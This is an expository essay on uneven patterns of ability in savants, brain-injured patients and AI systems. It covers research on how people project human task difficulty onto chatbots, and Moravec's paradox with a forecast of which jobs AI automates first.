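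Bernard Rimland's surveys of parents, published in 1978, suggest that about one autistic person in ten has a talent well above their other abilities. Among people with other developmental or intellectual disabilities, the share may be between 0.1% and 0.6%. *Savant skills in autism* (Howlin, Goode and colleagues, 2009) reports a share of 28.5%, or 39 of the 137 autistic people studied.

Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) point out in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* that the estimates differ largely because researchers use different definitions. Howlin and colleagues counted skills that parents described as outstanding, both for that person and for the population. They also counted people with an exceptional score on one part of an intelligence test, whom a survey of parents could easily miss. Researchers would find more savants if they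 required only that a skill stand out from the person's other abilities, and far fewer if they required a skill that would be remarkable in anybody.

Nobody in the study with a non-verbal IQ below 50 had a savant skill. This is some evidence against the idea that an exceptional skill can develop in complete isolation from other abilities, though it comes from a single sample.

Kim Peek, the savant who inspired the film *Rain Man*, reportedly knew 9,000 books by heart, along with all the area codes and zip codes in the United States, but he could not button his clothes or manage daily chores. Some of his scores on IQ tests were in the superior range and others in the range of intellectual disability. His overall IQ was 87, which normally suggests someone a little below average at most things, but the psychological report concluded that this figure did not validly describe his ability. Scientific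 American presents his case as support for the theory that people have several separate intelligences. One case cannot settle whether that is true of people in general, but it shows that an average can be nearly useless for describing one person.

The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who could read, write or translate some 15 to 20 languages, though not all of them well. He could not look after himself, and he did poorly on non-verbal intelligence tests. He picked up words and word endings very easily, but when he spoke or translated he tended to follow English word order. Smith and Tsimpli also taught him an invented language with some rules that no human language has, such as attaching an ending to the third word of a sentence, whatever that word was. He never mastered that rule, so his talent was for languages of the human type and not for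 codes in general. His case is still hard to explain under the clustering assumption, because verbal skill usually goes with general ability.

### What calendar calculators do

A calendar calculator is a person who can name the day of the week for a given date. Researchers have studied the skill extensively because it is easy to test and many people who have it struggle with ordinary arithmetic. In 1983, O'Connor and Hermelin tested eight calendar calculators on dates between 1963 and 1993 to find out whether they used mathematics or memory (*Idiot savant calendrical calculators*).

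Anyone who knows the structure of the calendar needs to memorise less of it. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date moves forward by one weekday from one year to the next, or by two if there is a 29 February in between. Over 28 years there are usually seven such days, and the total shift is

$$28 + 7 = 35 = 5 \times 7$$

That is exactly five weeks, so 1942 has the same calendar as 1914. There are only 14 possible calendars, because a year can begin on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year.

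Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012), in *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*, tested whether savants' memories follow this structure. They asked savants to memorise lists of eight dates without calculating. Seven savants remembered an average of 6.3 dates when the dates in a list were 28 years apart, but only 4.0 when they were 11 years apart and 4.1 when they were 17 years apart. Every list was equally regular, and the dates within each half of a list fell on the same weekday, so the most likely reason for the difference is that the savants' knowledge was organised around the 28-year cycle. Eight savants also remembered more dates when all the dates in a list fell on the same weekday (5.9 against 3.9).

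The samples were tiny, and the researchers could not find comparison participants who remembered enough dates to make a fair test. But other findings also suggest that savants do more than recite a memorised calendar. Some can answer questions about years beyond those in printed perpetual calendars. Many can work backwards, for example by giving the date of the second Monday in March 1983. They remember ordinary words no better than comparison participants do.

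Few savants can state the rules they use. F.C., a man described in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, named the correct weekday for 90% of both past and future dates. He said he thought in musical notes, with C as Monday and D as Tuesday, which explains how he labels the days but not how he works out which day a date falls on.

### Four accounts of savant skill

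Practice explains much of savants' skill at calendar calculation. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* describes it as a skill that people acquire through an obsessive preoccupation with calendars, and notes that the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway had it too. The education magazine Tes reported on a professor who matched the best savants in a test that included dates up to the year 820,000, though he struggled to list years in which 1 March fell on a Wednesday. Most people could probably learn to do some of this but don't want to. But practice alone doesn't explain every case. The psychologist Richard Cowan followed two boys, aged five and six, who had already noticed regularities in the calendar and could use them to answer questions.

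Exceptional memory describes Peek better than calendar calculators, whose advantage seems limited to calendars. Some savants may have more general strengths. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants with autism spectrum* (2017) found highly superior working memory in autistic children with savant skills, who also outscored other children on tests of analytic skills. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* found that autistic savants who reported more savant skills also reported stronger technical and spatial abilities. Self-reports are weak evidence, but if this finding is right, abilities cluster somewhat even among savants.

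A third account attributes savant skills to perception. Many autistic people attend closely to details and less to the overall picture, which could help them notice individual dates, notes or lines in a drawing. This would explain why savant skills are so much more common in autism than in other conditions. Whether it explains calendar calculation is less clear, because a person who noticed only single dates would not find a 28-year cycle. Heavey and colleagues point out that autistic people often have difficulty extracting patterns and rules, which makes the savants' organised knowledge surprising.

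The most dramatic account is that injury releases skills that were already there. Treffert (2014) lists a boy who showed mechanical skills after a bullet wound to the left side of his brain, an eight-year-old who began to calculate dates after surgeons removed the left hemisphere, and 12 people who developed artistic or musical skills during a form of dementia. These cases show that new skills can appear after brain damage, but not that the skills existed before it. The skills could instead come from practice, since an injured person may lose interest in other activities and practise one thing for hours a day. Doctors are also more likely to publish a report about a patient who starts painting than about the many who do not, so collections of such cases don't show how often new skills appear.

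The best general explanation of savant skills seems to be practice, guided by an unusually strong interest and sometimes by unusual perception. If that is right, most people's abilities may go together partly because school and daily life make them practise many things. Someone who spends most of their waking hours on calendars can develop a very different pattern of abilities.

### How much the cases prove

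Critics have disputed the inference from a double dissociation to separate parts of the mind. David Plaut's 1995 paper *Double dissociation without modularity* used artificial neural networks that had learned to link written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections made a network worse at abstract words such as "truth", while damage to another set could make it worse at concrete words such as "chair". Yet the network had no part dedicated to either type of word. It used all its connections for both types, but to different degrees. *Systemic neuropsychology* likewise treats double dissociation as a possible result of changes in how a whole system works, rather than as near-direct evidence for modules.

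Plaut's networks are consistent with the proof, which rules out a single resource but leaves the alternative open. Even in a network with no separate modules for two abilities, one can fail while the other survives. This makes the result more useful for judging AI, because a system can have an uneven profile of abilities without a human-like division into modules.

Guy Van Orden and colleagues raised a different objection in *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001). Researchers look for "pure" cases, patients who have lost one ability and nothing else that matters. But they need a theory of the mind's parts to decide what else matters, and they then use the patients they chose as evidence for that theory. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes a similar dispute over whether the method is valid only if the mind consists of modules. Selection also affects which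 patients other people hear about. *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* defends the study of single patients but accepts that the field may have paid less attention to abilities that fail together than to those that fail separately.

H.M. and D.F. became famous because they were unusual, so cases like theirs are a poor guide to how often abilities separate. A thousand patients with moderate losses in every ability would have attracted much less attention. This selection bias matters less for the question of whether abilities can separate at all, since one well-tested pair of patients is enough to answer it.

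Studies of groups of patients show that abilities tend to be impaired together, but that some patients do much worse at one than another. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* reports on 30 people with damage to a bundle of nerve fibres that connects language areas. Their scores for naming pictures and for repeating words correlated at 0.73, so patients who were bad at one were usually bad at the other. But predictions based only on this correlation would have been badly wrong for at least two patients. One named 95% of the pictures but repeated only 60% of the words, while another named 28% of the pictures and repeated every word correctly.

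Lesion studies also support a biological basis for the g factor. In 2010 Jan Gläscher and colleagues compared the injuries and test scores of 241 patients and linked lower scores on this factor to damage in a network connecting frontal and parietal areas, mainly on the left. Injuries there tend to impair many abilities at once. The brain therefore seems to have some parts that many tasks use and others that few tasks use, as process overlap theory predicts.

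These cases are compatible with the positive manifold, which barely changes if a few people among thousands lose their grammar and keep their arithmetic. The patients show that a mind can exist without the usual human clustering of abilities. They are weaker evidence about whether a mind can *develop* without it, because H.M., D.F. and Varley's three men all acquired their abilities in the usual way before their brain damage. Savants are better evidence on that question, because many of them never had similar levels of ability across different tasks.

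### From aphasia to language models

Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues applied this research to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They distinguished formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language to get things done. Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowing about the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. In humans, the two rely on largely different brain systems. The researchers judged that language models had come close to human level in formal competence but remained patchy in functional competence.

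The aphasia studies undermine two inferences that work fairly well with people: that a fluent speaker must be a good thinker, and that a system that reasons badly has not really mastered language. The studies show that grammar and reasoning need not vary together.

However, the patients show only that language and reasoning can separate in a human brain. A language model learns about both from the same text and may use the same connections for both, so the two may not separate there. Some of the weaknesses that Mahowald and colleagues described have also shrunk, and a year after their paper, Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Its extra mathematical training fits their view that models would need more than word prediction to reason well. But a language model need not always lack reasoning in the way that Varley's patients lacked grammar.

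People sometimes call a model that is brilliant at one thing and hopeless at another an "idiot savant", an old and now offensive name for people like Peek. The comparison corrects the clustering assumption by reminding people that an outstanding skill is weak evidence about a system's other abilities. But it replaces one human template, the ordinary clever person, with another, the savant, and language models fit both poorly.

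A savant usually has one or a few exceptional skills alongside general impairment. A large language model can write software, translate, summarise legal documents and answer questions about medicine, with failures scattered among these successes. Savant skills typically grow out of a strong interest in one subject, whereas developers train these models on text about nearly everything. Their weaknesses also differ. Peek found abstraction difficult and took some remarks literally, which doctors and relatives of other savants would recognise. No known human condition makes a person advise, as a language model has, walking to a car wash 50 metres away but driving to one 3 kilometres away.

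The label also makes the weaknesses sound permanent. Peek had his disabilities all his life, although he began to learn the piano in his fifties. A developer can retrain or replace a model within months, and the new version may lack some of the old weaknesses and have new ones.

The research on calendar calculators is more useful for thinking about AI than the label "savant" is. People often ask whether a language model reasons or merely remembers, much as O'Connor and Hermelin asked whether savants used mathematics or memory. The savants used a mixture of both, which most of them could not describe. Heavey and colleagues studied this mixture by testing savants with lists of dates that differed only in whether they followed a calendar rule. The paired car-wash scenarios test language models in a similar way.

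## How people read AI successes and failures as if they were human

Few people meet someone like D.F. or Kim Peek. The people they know mostly fail hard tasks before easy ones, so it is natural to expect the same of a chatbot. Human projection means predicting how well an AI system will do a task from features that predict how well people will do it, such as how hard people find it. In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux modeled this idea mathematically and tested it in the laboratory and on parents who could choose to use a chatbot.

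### What the observer assumes

In the model, an observer tries to predict how often an agent, either a person or an AI system, will succeed at various tasks. The observer assumes that each agent has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The observer also assumes that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Designers of school tests rely on similar assumptions to score pupils, so these assumptions are sensible when the agent is a person.

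Projection comes in when the observer has to judge how hard a task is for a machine. Let $\delta_H$ be the task's difficulty for people and $\delta_A$ its real difficulty for the AI system. The observer perceives a mixture of the two:

$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the degree of projection. An observer with $\lambda = 0$ sees how hard each task actually is for the machine, while one with $\lambda = 1$ assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the machine.

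An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a person is equally likely to be strong or weak at some subject. A strong person passes easy tasks 98% of the time and hard ones 60% of the time, and a weak person passes them 70% and 10% of the time. Before seeing any results, the observer should give this person a 35% chance of passing a hard task. Then the person fails an easy one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are strong drops from 50% to about 6%:

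$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{easy failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.30} = 0.0625$$

The chance that they pass a hard task is now $0.0625 \times 0.60 + 0.9375 \times 0.10$, or about 13%.

Now suppose a machine is also equally likely to be strong or weak, but its success doesn't depend on how hard humans find a task. It passes 85% of tasks if it is strong and 55% if it is weak. Failing the same easy task lowers its chance of passing a hard one only from 70% to 62.5%.

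| Result the observer has seen | Person's chance of passing a hard task | Machine's chance of passing a hard task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 70% |
| Failed an easy task | 13% | 62.5% |
| Failed a hard task | 25% | 62.5% |
| Passed an easy task | 39% | 73% |
| Passed a hard task | 53% | 73% |

Failing an easy task lowers the estimate of a person's ability so much because a weak person is 15 times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy task, but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one. A weak machine is three times as likely as a strong one to fail either kind of task. Someone who used the person's numbers for this machine would give up on it after it failed one easy task, although it would still pass most hard ones. The example drops only the difficulty assumption. The clustering assumption still holds, since a strong machine does better than a weak one at everything.

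### Predictions about a maths test

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict an AI system's results. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international study that tests school pupils in mathematics and science, and gave them to adults online. They measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people. Its results were uncorrelated with human difficulty, and it failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because many of the problems were not available online.

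Another 222 participants then predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on these problems, and another 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimated chance of success by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed with the share of people who failed. Participants therefore expected too much of it on the problems people found easiest, where they gave it about a 90% chance, and too little on those people found hardest, where they gave it about 65%.

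The slope for ChatGPT may be shallower because many participants treated it as a person who is good at maths. Participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths than the average person, and difficulty matters less for a strong candidate. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, the slope for people was −0.35, nearly the same as for ChatGPT. The shallower slope may therefore not mean that people project only about half of human difficulty onto AI.

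In another part of the experiment, participants saw one of ChatGPT's results and revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both differences fit projection, but the second is small, so in this experiment human difficulty did more to make people overestimate ChatGPT after a success on a hard problem than to make them dismiss it after a failure on an easy one. The researchers suggest that people also generalise directly between similar tasks, so a failure on an easy problem may have seemed less relevant to a hard one.

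ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and its flat failure rate does not describe current models. The finding is about the observers, who judged the system by what humans find difficult without any evidence that this applied to it. How wrong they would be about a current model depends on how well human difficulty predicts its failures.

### Using AI for everything or for nothing

The model predicts that a manager who projects fully will never settle on using AI for only some tasks, even when that would be best. If the manager sees an AI system beat the staff at hard tasks, the manager concludes that the system has more ability than the staff and must therefore be better at the easy tasks too. If the system does worse than the staff, the manager concludes that it is worse at everything.

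Dreyfuss and Raux tested a version of this with two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best choice was people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones. In each of 60 practice decisions, participants picked a person or the AI to solve a problem and saw whether their pick got it right. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

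Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human name and a humanlike logo, whose answers to sample questions appeared as if someone were typing them. Others worked with a "black box" that the researchers described in impersonal language. In the Morgan group, 34% chose AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. A larger share of the black-box group made the best choice (73%, compared with 55% of the Morgan group).

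These groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but people did not make the best choice more often. The researchers think many people in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. That explanation is plausible, but the result on over-adoption is more reliable than the result on better decisions because it appeared in both samples. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but over-adoption remained less common after the researchers adjusted for these expectations.

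Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants found the best choice, so full projection describes only some people. The error also did fairly little harm here. On the final 20 problems, the best choice would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using AI for everything and 10.1 for using people for everything. Over-adoption would do far more harm if the easy tasks included one where a mistake could injure somebody.

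### A parenting chatbot that misread questions

Projection can involve features other than difficulty. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matched each question to one of a stock of answers that humans had checked. When it went wrong, it gave a good answer to a different question. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

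The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. One group saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and the other saw stranger mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless. The strange mistakes reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the strange-mistake group and 15 (3.3%) in the other group used Dewey within three weeks, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

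Dewey was accurate on most questions, and a strange mistake did not mean it would do worse on the next question. The parents could not have known this. A person who gave an answer about baby food would seem not to be listening at all.

### Which answers change people's minds

People use language models for many subjects besides maths. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise across subjects in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles.

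For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They tended to generalise between subjects that seemed related, for instance from chemistry to metabolism, but not from a television sitcom to arithmetic. They were more cautious in assuming that abilities cluster than the general factor in human test scores would justify. By contrast, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found in a different experiment that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

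Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey responses and used it to predict how people would react to thousands of other pairs. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour would do little to change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would probably change them. Projection predicts this pattern for easy tasks.

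Such reactions can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. People may conclude that the second model is good at all mathematics and give it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will be right two-thirds of the time. The simpler model will always be right because people use it only for arithmetic.

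The researchers also looked for this effect in eight real models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when the researchers assumed that people would use a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but it came last when the assumed threshold was 99% confidence. The evidence for this reversal is weak. Scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers used predicted beliefs, not those of people who had actually used these models. The score also adjusts for how often each model is wrong. At the 99% threshold, it mostly reflects how strongly people doubted the wrong answers, and giving fewer wrong answers doesn't in itself raise a model's score.

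### Consultants who trusted GPT-4 too far

The best-known example of misplaced trust in a real profession comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), the study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that introduced the term in its title. It compared Boston Consulting Group consultants who had access to GPT-4 with others who worked without it, 758 in all according to Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

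The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong, in which consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4. According to MIT Sloan, the limits of GPT-4's abilities were not obvious even to these highly skilled workers.

This fits the idea that people who see a system do well at one demanding task expect it to do well at another. But the study did not measure what the consultants believed about GPT-4 or how hard they thought the tasks were. They may have accepted a wrong answer because it was well written, or because checking it took time. The case dates from 2023, and a current model might well solve it.

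### A result that does not fit so neatly

If people expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do, errors on easy tasks should put them off a tool more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger diagrams with branches. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

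Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A random price decided whether a bid succeeded, and successful bidders paid that price instead of their bid, so participants had reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. It differed little between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and errors on hard ones ($0.25), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

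Some other results point towards projection. Errors on easy diagrams did more than errors on hard ones to lower people's scores on a survey about how useful they expected AI to be. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs a new test.

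Anthis and colleagues explain the weak effect by distinguishing alignment (the tool behaves as the user expected) from clarity (the user knows what the tool can do). A tool that fails on every simple diagram and succeeds on every complex one is strange, but its pattern is easy to learn.

The design of the experiment may also explain the result, because participants who saw the tool fail at easy diagrams also saw it succeed at hard ones. In the invented example above, a person who fails an easy task and passes a hard one has a 24% chance of passing the next hard task, compared with 29% for a person who passes the easy task and fails the hard one. This 5-point gap is much smaller than the 12-point gap between an easy failure and a hard failure when each is seen on its own. In the Rasch model, one of the simplest models of test scores, the gap vanishes, because only the number of correct answers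 matters when everyone attempts the same tasks. Even people who projected fully might therefore have bid much the same in both conditions. The experiment is good evidence that an odd pattern of errors does not by itself drive most people away, but weak evidence against projection.

### When human difficulty is a reasonable guide

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias, because an observer with little information may have nothing better to go on. They derive the degree of projection from a simple model of a rational observer who starts from human difficulty and adjusts after receiving some imprecise evidence about what the machine finds hard:

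$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_H^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ measures how imprecise the evidence is, and $\sigma_H^2$ measures how far the observer thinks the machine's difficulties may depart from human ones. Someone who has hardly used a chatbot has very imprecise evidence, so they should rely mostly on human difficulty. As the evidence improves, $\lambda$ should fall. Projection becomes a mistake when people are too sure that machines resemble humans (a $\sigma_H^2$ that is too small) or ignore good evidence that machines differ from humans.

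Judging an AI system on each kind of task separately is safer than projecting the human pattern of abilities onto it, but slower. Someone who keeps separate records for 50 kinds of task learns about only one of them from each result. Projection lets people draw conclusions about all 50 at once, and these conclusions are useful where human difficulty predicts the system's failures. Such rough guesses are good enough for low-stakes choices, such as whether to ask a chatbot for a recipe, but not for deciding whether a system can check drug doses without supervision.

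People also judge difficulty by their own experience. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants tried to recognise images with an automated aid. When the aid was right, their trust rose more if they had got the image wrong themselves. When it was wrong, their trust fell slightly more if they had got the image right. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar habit in predictions about choices. People projected their own choices onto AI about as much as onto other people, but they predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately.

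### What reduces projection

The black-box experiment suggests that companies could reduce projection by making their products seem less human. This has a commercial cost, because humanlike features tend to increase trust. Dreyfuss and Raux also propose short notices about where a system tends to fail, and training that accounts for how reasonable a mistake looks to people. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that developers should try to make failures easier for people to detect and interpret, as well as less frequent. These proposals are sensible, but neither paper shows that they work.

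Experience should help, though it may not be enough. In the Morgan group, a third of participants still chose AI for everything after 60 practice decisions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that learning is hard because users cannot see in advance where a system is reliable, so even a system that performs very well on average can be difficult to use well. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people who were new to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. These users based their expectations on the results they happened to get, because the products gave few clear signs of what to expect.

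Users can speed up this learning by testing a system before they depend on it. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some participants tested an AI partner on moves where the right choice seemed obvious, and used the results to decide when to rely on it later. Low-stakes trials are a good idea, but users who choose obvious cases are again judging the AI as if it were human. We learn little when a person passes an obvious test and a great deal when they fail one, but neither need be true of a machine. A better trial uses a random sample of the tasks the system will do, including ones that seem too easy to be worth checking.

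People can learn a pattern of abilities unlike their own. As Anthis and colleagues point out, nobody loses faith in a calculator because it can't hold a conversation. But a calculator's abilities are narrow and stay the same for years. Each time a chatbot's developer replaces the model, users have to check whether what they learned about the old one is still true.

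## Moravec's paradox and what it predicts

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly, yet nobody has built a robot that can tidy a desk as well as a child. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, generalised from contrasts like this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that getting computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers was fairly easy, but getting them to see and move as well as a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Moravec's paradox is the claim that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Anyone who relies on it still uses human difficulty to predict what machines can do, but assumes the relationship is reversed.

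AI researchers had noticed the pattern earlier. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, pointed out that programs had mastered "grown-up" subjects before childish ones. James Slagle's 1961 program needed only about 100 facts to solve calculus problems well enough to get an A on an MIT exam. Terry Winograd's program of around 1970 needed about 1,000 to stack toy blocks and put them in boxes. Minsky concluded that experts can often rely on deep but narrow knowledge, while common sense takes many kinds of knowledge and many ways of combining them. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he added that people notice simple mental processes that work badly more than complex ones that work perfectly, so they misjudge which of their skills are simple.

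The roboticist Rodney Brooks later complained that early researchers had equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He expected machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would keep theirs for decades.

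### The argument from evolution

The paradox surprised researchers at MIT and Stanford in the early 1970s, when they connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalls that programs for pure reasoning did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. The robot programs often failed completely, and did much worse than a six-month-old baby.

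Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do these tasks efficiently. Every healthy person has these skills and uses them without conscious effort, so nobody is impressed by them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is not well organised for it. It feels difficult because people are bad at it, but until recently they had no machines to compare themselves with and could not tell how bad they were.

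In this argument, "hard for machines" means that it is hard for them to match human performance. People are extremely good at seeing and poor at arithmetic, so a vision program has a much higher standard to meet than an arithmetic program. Moravec mentions William Shanks, who spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits and published the result in 1873. Every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a new computer calculated more than a billion digits during a few months of testing.

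### How much computing power a brain is worth

Moravec also tried to measure the gap. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand it unusually well and have written robot vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

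$$100 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 = 10^9$$

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina and multiplied:

$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}$$

That is 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, checked this figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one-thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction and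 would probably have found one-third or one-three-hundredth plausible too.

Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the brain is also unreliable. His own figures give the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. If he had scaled by neurons instead of size, he would have estimated the brain's computing power at 1 million MIPS, which Deep Blue had already exceeded. His 1988 estimate, based on the same figure for the retina, was ten trillion operations per second, a tenth of the later one. But even a hundredfold error would shift the forecast date by only about ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months.

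These estimates gave Moravec a second explanation of the paradox, separate from the age of a skill. In *The Universal Robot*, he judged the average computer of the time to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. On this view, machines master a task once they have as much computing power as the brain devotes to it. He pictured human abilities as a slowly flooding landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He thought machine perception had barely improved partly because AI programs ran on computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990.

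The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If perception is hard because evolution found exceptionally good methods, faster computers may not be enough. If it is hard because it takes a lot of computing, it will become easier on a fairly predictable schedule. According to Moravec (1998), *Mind Children* predicted humanlike performance on a $10,000 personal computer in 40 years, which would be 2028.

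### A forecast of which jobs go first

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, turned the idea into a forecast about jobs. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, first estimated the brain's computing power from its synapses. It has about 100 trillion, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second, which gives between $10^{14}$ and $10^{16}$ operations a second. Moravec's later figure is at the bottom of this range, and a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, has similar raw power. Current AI systems also learn from far more data than a person does but still do worse at some tasks, so Erdil infers that the brain must use better algorithms for those tasks.

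The human genome is too small for evolution to have written the brain's knowledge directly into it. It has about 3 billion base pairs, less than a gigabyte of information, while 100 trillion synapses would hold about 100 terabytes at one byte each. Erdil concludes that evolution instead improved the brain's general design and how it learns. Babies still have to learn to see and grasp, but they may start with excellent methods for learning.

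A skill's age alone does not explain how much evolution improved it. Basic communication is old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds the condition that doing better at a skill must have brought large gains in survival or reproduction. Communication fails this test, he argues, because being good at it is of little use when the other members of a species are bad at it. His argument is plausible, but the added condition makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever an old skill turns out to be easy for machines, someone can say that evolution never selected strongly for it.

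To get around this, Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ. Where selection has been strong, nearly everyone ends up close to the same high level. People's metabolisms don't differ tenfold in efficiency, though mathematicians may well differ that much in productivity. People tend to call a task easy when the best performers are not much better than the average person, which is why well-optimised skills look easy. Erdil's rule is that AI should automate a task earlier when there is a larger gap between the average person and the best people after equal training. He calls this one signal among many. It conflicts with at least one item on his own list, since he expects surgery to resist automation even though surgeons probably differ a good deal in skill.

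The forecast, published in December 2024, also takes into account how much training data exists:

| Automated earlier | Automated later |
|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Car repair |
| Software engineering | Plumbing |
| Novels, music and digital art | Surgery |
| Parts of senior management that people can do remotely | |

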